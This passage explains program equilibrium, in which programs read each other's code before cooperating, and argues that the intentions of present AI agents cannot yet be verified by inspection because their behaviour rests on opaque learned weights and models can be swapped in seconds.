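The most important difference would be the ability to inspect an agent's code. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered programs that read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. A program can be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies will cooperate even in a single encounter, and neither owner gains by substituting a program that cheats, because the other would detect the change and refuse to cooperate. Mihály Bárász and colleagues showed in 2014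 that some programs can cooperate without being identical, by proving facts about each other's behaviour. This would address Fearon's problem, since the program that makes the promise also carries it out.

A rival cannot reliably learn what a present AI agent intends by inspecting it. The agent's behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them what it would do in a rare crisis. The rival would also need proof that the program it inspected was the one controlling the chips and factories. If inspectors could establish all this, they would know what the agent meant to do with its resources, as they could infer an owner's intentions from a fort. But the finding would hold only until someone loaded a different model, which can take a few seconds.
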